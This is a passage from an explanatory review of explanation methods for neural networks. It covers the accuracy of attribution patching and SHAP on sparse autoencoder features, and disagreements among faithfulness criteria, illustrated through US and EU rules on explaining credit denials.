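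Kramár and colleagues made two changes to reduce such misses. First, for the values that determine attention, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only from there on. In the example, this gives the right answer in all three rows, because everything after the sigmoid is linear. The second change deals with cancellation. Suppose a component raises the score by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.5 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate falls to 0.05. To keep one cancellation from hiding the component, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the estimates. This takes an extra backward pass for each layer.

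### How accurate the estimates are

Measurements of attribution patching's accuracy vary widely. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that its estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the true effects of connections between components. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested fourteen combinations of model and task. The average error on the five most important components was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects.

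In one example, GPT-2, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". One attention head, a component that detects repeated words, had a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest. Attribution patching estimated its effect at 0.174, which ranked it 27th.

Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the later network's nonlinear response to the patch. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated, so a correction based on the component alone doesn't work. They add half the second derivative, calculated through the whole network, times the square of the change. This raised the attention head's estimate to 0.404 and its rank to 12th. It lowered the error in thirteen of the fourteen combinations but raised it from 22% to 47% in the other.

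In the sigmoid example, the extra term barely improves the estimate for the change from 6 to 0, moving it only from −0.15 to −0.59. Dividing the change into five equal steps and recalculating both derivatives at each step gives −4.88, close to the true −4.98. Zhang and Wang's five-step version likewise reduced the 47% error to 18%. Like Integrated Gradients, this approach uses derivatives from several points along the path.

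Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, combine gradient estimates with actual patching. They patch a representative sample of components, take the median error of the gradient estimates for that sample, and add it to the estimates for the components they didn't patch. They spend the remaining time patching the components with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending all of the time on those components. The sample has to be representative, because a correction taken from the components with the largest estimates usually made the estimates worse.

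They also learned each component's typical error from earlier prompts. This reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on a fact-completion task, but increased it by 52% for one model on another task. Anyone who tries this on a new task should therefore hold out some exact measurements to check it.

Attribution patching can also fail almost completely. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested it on two models that control robots from images and written instructions. For one of them, π0.5, the correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.09 and not statistically significant. Altering direction words had the largest positive effect of any alteration when estimated from the gradient, but a negative effect when measured by patching.

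### Attributing to features of a sparse autoencoder

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so scoring neurons may not explain much. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's internal values as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. Researchers hope each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as praise or a place name.

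Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether SHAP attributions identify the features that affect GPT-2's output. They used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features and trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive. They applied SHAP to the probe and averaged the attributions over 2,000 sentences. Then they raised each of 116 selected features inside GPT-2 and measured how much this changed the model's logit for "wonderful" minus its logit for "awful".

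SHAP's ranking of the features by importance correlated with the measured effects at 0.256 for a linear probe and 0.279 for a small neural network. Integrated Gradients reached 0.278 on the neural network. These correlations are statistically significant but weak, and none remained significant after correction for multiple tests when the researchers repeated the experiment on random samples of 20 features. SHAP showed no significant agreement with either probe on whether a feature pushes towards "wonderful" or "awful". The attribution methods agreed with each other much better, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 on the neural network, so their agreement is poor evidence that they are right about GPT-2.

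The test is weaker evidence against SHAP than it appears, because SHAP explained the probe, while the intervention changed GPT-2. A probe can use a feature that GPT-2's later layers don't use, so even a perfect explanation of the probe could be wrong about GPT-2.

Averaging the SHAP values can also hide the direction of a feature's effect. With a linear probe, a feature's average SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its average in the test sentences and its average in the baseline sentences. Both sets came from the same collection, so this difference is mostly due to chance. A feature with a weight of 2 that averages 0.50 in the test sentences and 0.52 in the baseline has an average SHAP value of −0.04, although raising the feature always raises the probe's score. The probe's raw weights don't have this problem and had a correlation of 0.410 with the measured direction.

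Attributing GPT-2's own output gives a very different result. Zhang and Wang applied attribution patching to about 2,500 sparse autoencoder features at each of two layers, using the sentences about John and Mary. The estimates correlated with exact patching at above 0.999. The task, layers and autoencoders differed from those in the SHAP test, so the two figures aren't a direct comparison of methods. But the high correlation shows that gradients can predict the effects of interventions on such features very well when the gradient and the intervention concern the same output and the same change.

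### Does patching explain how the model works?

Unlike tests on inputs, patching can distinguish two networks that compute the same function in different ways. If one network relies on component A and the other on component B, patching A changes only the first network's output. Because patching shows where in the network information travels, it provides some evidence about Fong and Vedaldi's "how" question.

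For the layers above the patch, though, the result is still an answer to a "what" question, because it records how their output responds to a changed input. In the Barcelona example, the patched component might hold the country, or it might hold the city's name for a later component to look up. In both cases, replacing its value with the one from Beijing would make "Spain" less probable.

The effect of patching also depends on the second text, from which the value is copied. A value from a prompt about Madrid might leave "Spain" just as probable, even if the component is essential, because Madrid is also in Spain. And although the network did produce the Beijing value, it may never produce that value alongside the remaining values from Barcelona, which is similar to the problem with grey holes in photographs.

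Finally, patching one component at a time can miss a mechanism that has a backup. If either of two components is enough to produce "Spain", patching either one alone has no effect, just as hiding one ear has no effect on the OR classifier. Zhang and colleagues point out that accurate estimates for single components don't establish that a circuit, a group of components that work together, is faithful when researchers intervene on the whole group. Zhang and Wang tested circuit faithfulness separately in six combinations of model and task. In five of them, the circuits chosen with their five-step estimates did better on both measures than those chosen with attribution patching.

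## Credit denial notices and criteria that disagree

In the United States, a lender that turns down a loan application must send the applicant an adverse action notice, which either gives the principal reasons or says that the applicant has a right to ask for them. The requirement dates from the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and Regulation B sets out the details. Lenders have long scored applications with simple points systems, but some now use machine learning models. The reasons in a notice may then come from an attribution method, so whether the attribution is faithful becomes partly a legal question.

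### What a notice has to say

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the federal agency in charge of Regulation B. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of its official interpretation of the regulation, requires the reasons for a denial to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the lender used a scoring system, the notice may list only factors that the system scored, and it must include every factor that was a principal reason.

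This puts faithfulness ahead of plausibility. A lender whose system marked an applicant down for the age of a car has to give "age of automobile" as a reason, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. The reasons must also explain the lender's decision to deny credit. Passing on the list of key factors that comes with a credit score is not enough, because that list explains only the score. If an application passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then rejects it, the reasons must come from the officer's review.

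In other respects the requirements are loose. A lender may choose how many reasons to give, though more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The notice can list "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The lender can also choose how to select the reasons, and the interpretation gives two acceptable methods. Both list the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, which is taken either over applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark or over all applicants.

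The two methods can give different answers, which is the baseline problem again. Suppose a points system gives an applicant 10 points for income and 20 for payment history. Compared with applicants near the pass mark, who average 30 and 35, the applicant falls short by 20 and 15, so income is the main reason for the denial. Compared with all applicants, who average 25 and 38, the applicant falls short by 15 and 18, so payment history is the main reason.

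The CFPB (2023) wrote in a circular that credit denial notices help prevent and identify discrimination, because lenders must explain their decisions, and help applicants improve their credit or correct a lender's mistakes. With an inaccurate notice, a lender could hide a denial based on race behind an innocuous reason, and an applicant could spend a year fixing something that made no difference.

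The CFPB withdrew that circular in May 2025, along with another from 2022 and dozens of other documents. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the two circulars had clarified that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to decisions made by complex algorithms. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the CFPB said that it would now issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on lenders, that it was cutting back its own enforcement, and that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final". Such guidance is generally not binding, so the withdrawal did not change the Act, Regulation B or the official interpretation. A lender that sends inaccurate notices probably now has less to fear from the CFPB, although state authorities and other federal regulators share some of its powers.

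In April 2026 the CFPB changed other parts of Regulation B. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the new rule removed the "effects test", under which a lending policy could count as discriminatory because of its effects. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricted special lending programmes based on race, colour, national origin or sex. The Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), gives the rule's effective date as 21 July 2026.

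The three changes are now being challenged in court. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from an organisation representing the plaintiffs, describes a lawsuit filed on 29 October. This is the second lawsuit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The rule left the notice requirement in place, and the October lawsuit doesn't challenge that requirement.

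### Three criteria and their formulas

The law requires accurate reasons but gives no formula for accuracy, and researchers have proposed many. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations, sorted their measures into 41 groups, and found no consensus about which to use. Three well-known measures show how much such measures can disagree. In the formulas, s(x) is the score for the class or decision being explained.

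Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, introduced, treats an attribution as a set of predictions about how the score will change. A computer draws a random change I, subtracts it from the input and compares the prediction with what happens:

infidelity = average over I of [sum over i of (attribution of i × Iᵢ) − (s(x) − s(x − I))]²

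An infidelity of 0 means that every prediction was right.

The other two measures apply to a list of features, R, with no numbers attached. Jay DeYoung and colleagues proposed them in 2020 for text classifiers, where R is a selection of words:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

An explanation does well if it has high comprehensiveness, meaning the score falls when the listed features are removed, and low sufficiency, meaning the score stays high when only those features are kept.

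When both ears are visible, an explanation might name only the left one. For the OR classifier, hiding the left ear leaves the score at 1, so comprehensiveness is 1 − 1 = 0, the worst possible result for this classifier. Showing only the left ear also gives a score of 1, so sufficiency is 1 − 1 = 0, which is perfect. For the AND classifier, the same explanation has a comprehensiveness of 1, which is perfect, and a sufficiency of 1, which is the worst possible.

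Infidelity can rank the same two attributions in opposite orders depending on which changes to the input are used. The OR classifier's two inputs are each 1 for a visible ear and 0 for a hidden one. If each change hides one ear, the attribution (0, 0) has an infidelity of 0 and (0.5, 0.5) has 0.25. If each change hides both ears, (0, 0) has an infidelity of 1, and (0.5, 0.5) has 0, as does any other attribution that sums to 1.

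Yeh and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the changes are tiny and affect one feature at a time, the attribution with the lowest infidelity is the gradient. If each change sets one feature to zero, the best attribution multiplied by the input gives the occlusion values. If the changes set random groups of features to zero, with the KernelSHAP weights, the same product gives the Shapley values. They present this as a strength because users can choose the changes that matter to them and work out the best attribution for those. But a claim of low infidelity can't be interpreted without knowing which changes were used.

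Shanklin and colleagues constructed a case in which all three measures disagree about one classifier and one input. The input has four features, all switched on, and a score of 20. Switching off a single feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. They compared three attributions, taking the two highest-ranked features of each as its list.

| Attribution | Features listed | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
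|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution ranks first on one measure. The attribution (12, 3, 2, 1) exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but features 1 and 2 on their own give a score of only 1 out of 20. The classifier isn't especially unusual, since switching on a feature never lowers its score.

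### What a criterion consists of

To locate such disagreements, Shanklin and colleagues divide a criterion into three parts: the set of altered inputs that it compares with the original input, a rule for assessing the classifier's response to each altered input, and a way of combining the assessments into a single number. They rewrote eight published criteria in this form and checked that each still ranked explanations exactly as before.

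| Criterion | Altered inputs | Favourable response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes | The score changes by the predicted amount | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random groups of features replaced with a baseline | The score falls more for groups with larger total attributions | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Listed features removed | The score falls | One comparison |
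| AOPC | More and more top-ranked features altered | The score falls | Average |
| Prediction gap, important features | Top-ranked features altered | The score changes in either direction | Average |
| Sufficiency | Only the listed features kept | The score stays high | One comparison |
| Insertion | More and more top-ranked features restored | The score is high | Average |
| Prediction gap, unimportant features | All other features altered | The score stays the same | Average |

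Infidelity and faithfulness correlation test the sizes of the attributions. Comprehensiveness, AOPC and the prediction gap for important features test whether the classifier depends on the features the explanation marks as important. Sufficiency, insertion and the prediction gap for unimportant features test whether it needs the others.

Comprehensiveness and prediction gap can disagree about an explanation even when they use the same altered image, because they differ only in whether a rise in the classifier's score counts for or against it. When Fong and Vedaldi blurred the bumper of a pickup truck, the probability of "pickup" rose by 0.133. With blurring as the alteration, an explanation that names the bumper has a comprehensiveness of −0.133, which is worse than naming something irrelevant. Its prediction gap is +0.133, which counts in its favour.

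The scheme covers only criteria that keep the classifier fixed and record its scores on altered inputs. This excludes ROAR, which retrains the network, and would also exclude tests that patch activations inside a network.

### Why the criteria disagree

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a single requirement, accuracy about the model's behaviour, that people have left incompletely specified. Only a definite claim can be accurate, and a list of features isn't one. "The left ear" could mean that the score depends on the left ear, which is false for the OR classifier, or that the left ear is enough for a high score, which is true. An attribution is just as ambiguous, since a reader can take it as a set of predicted changes, as a ranking, or as a way of picking out the top few features. On this view, anyone testing an explanation must first use its purpose to decide which claim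 to test.

One alternative is that all the criteria are imperfect measures of the same thing, in which case researchers should look for better measures. In 2020, Richard Tomsett and colleagues applied reliability tests from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, to criteria for saliency maps. According to Shanklin and colleagues, they found that the criteria did not measure the same notion of fidelity. This could be because the criteria are poor measures or because they accurately measure different things.

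Shanklin and colleagues reject the thermometer view because their rewritten criteria reproduce the originals exactly, which they take to show that the criteria define different quantities. This argument isn't conclusive, because a mercury thermometer measures a length and an electronic one measures a resistance, yet both indicate temperature. The OR classifier is better evidence. It has only four possible inputs, so we know its behaviour completely and don't have to estimate anything. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency still give opposite results for the left ear, and more careful measurement would not change that. With photographs, measurement problems such as out-of-distribution inputs presumably add to the disagreement.

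People may also have different concepts of faithfulness. One person might call an explanation faithful if it names features that the model's internal computation uses, and another if removing the named features lowers the score. Shanklin and colleagues reply that all eight criteria share a standard, because each uses the model's scores to evaluate explanations. But their scheme admits only criteria that do this, so the shared standard partly results from how they selected the criteria. Anyone who wants an explanation to answer Fong and Vedaldi's "how" question would object to that standard, whichever altered inputs were used.

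Incomplete specification therefore convincingly explains why criteria based on behaviour disagree, but it doesn't settle whether behaviour is all that matters. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to attributions and lists of features, and accept that the three accounts can all be true together.

### Shapley values for a denied applicant

Credit notices are a good test of whether a purpose can settle these choices. In 2022, Vijayan Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for writing such notices, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. Shanklin and colleagues examined this procedure. The lender's model predicts the probability p that an applicant will default, and the lender denies the loan if p is above a threshold. The procedure uses the log-odds of default, log(p / (1 − p)), as the score, so a higher score is worse for the applicant.

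The procedure groups related inputs into factors that an applicant can understand, such as credit history. It then computes a Shapley value for each factor, using an approved applicant's profile as the reference. The notice lists the factors with the largest values.

Nair and colleagues offered this as a way to write notices, and Shanklin and colleagues worked out which criterion of faithfulness it implies. In each trial, a random group of the applicant's factors, chosen using the KernelSHAP weights, is replaced with the reference values. The trial records how far the log-odds fall and what share of the factors named in the notice was in the group. The notice's score is the correlation between these two quantities across trials. Shanklin and colleagues proved that this correlation ranks notices of the same length in the same order as the average Shapley value of their named factors.

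They then asked whether the form of the notice, the rules and the purposes of disclosure justify two of the choices in this criterion. The first is the choice of reference. A notice explains why the lender denied the loan instead of approving it, so it should compare the applicant with someone who qualified, and preferably with someone who only just qualified, because the applicant wants to know how to reach the threshold. One of the two methods in the official interpretation makes this comparison. The Wells Fargo procedure also allows it, and can use the nearest point at which the model's decision would change, but Nair and colleagues illustrated the procedure with a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each input.

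This is a good argument for a reference near the threshold, though its legal part is weaker than the rest. The official interpretation also allows comparing the applicant with all applicants, so the rules permit a reference near the threshold but don't require one.

The second choice is to rank factors by Shapley value, which can conflict with ranking them by how much correcting each one would help the applicant. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation (the share of available credit a borrower is using) raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values are 2 each for history and utilisation, 3 for late payments and 2.5 for inquiries, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the utilisation alone would lower the log-odds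 by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the utilisation figure was a reporting error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

This could decide whether the applicant gets the loan. Suppose the reference applicant has none of these problems and the lender denies anyone whose log-odds are more than 6 above the reference. This applicant is 9.5 above it. Correcting late payments alone lowers the difference to 6.5 and correcting inquiries alone lowers it to 7, so the lender would still refuse. Correcting utilisation alone lowers it to 5.5, which is enough for approval.

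Comprehensiveness and sufficiency don't resolve the matter. The table applies both to three possible notices, using the log-odds as the score and replacing removed factors with their reference values.

| Factors named | Average Shapley value | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments, inquiries | 2.75 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Late payments, utilisation | 2.5 | 7 | 6.5 |
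| History, utilisation | 2 | 4 | 5.5 |

Of the three notices, the one the procedure would send scores best on sufficiency, but the one citing late payments and utilisation scores best on comprehensiveness.

Shanklin and colleagues show why naming the factors whose correction would help most fails as a general rule for lenders. Suppose the penalty of 4 applies if either history or utilisation is poor, as in the OR classifier. Correcting just one then changes nothing, so the rule would name neither, even though together they cause the largest penalty. The Shapley values are the same as before, so the procedure would send the same notice. But that notice now has the best comprehensiveness of the three, and the notice naming late payments and utilisation has the best sufficiency.

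The argument for Shapley values is that they divide a joint effect without counting it twice. That matters when the numbers have to add up, but a notice doesn't report any numbers. The regulation requires the principal reasons but doesn't specify how to rank factors that act together. Shanklin and colleagues don't settle this question, and they leave for later work whether a correlation is a suitable way to combine the comparisons. In their example, a lender could avoid the problem by listing all four factors, which is as many as the CFPB considers helpful, but this wouldn't work for a model with dozens of interacting factors.

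European law puts more weight on what would have changed the outcome. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 ruling on automated credit scoring, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that a company might meet the requirement by telling people how far changes in their data would have changed the result. An applicant with high utilisation would learn more from that than from a Shapley value.

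Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, provides for a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, including most that score individuals' credit. The explanation must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither "main elements" nor the American phrase "principal reasons" specifies how to choose between factors that matter only in combination.
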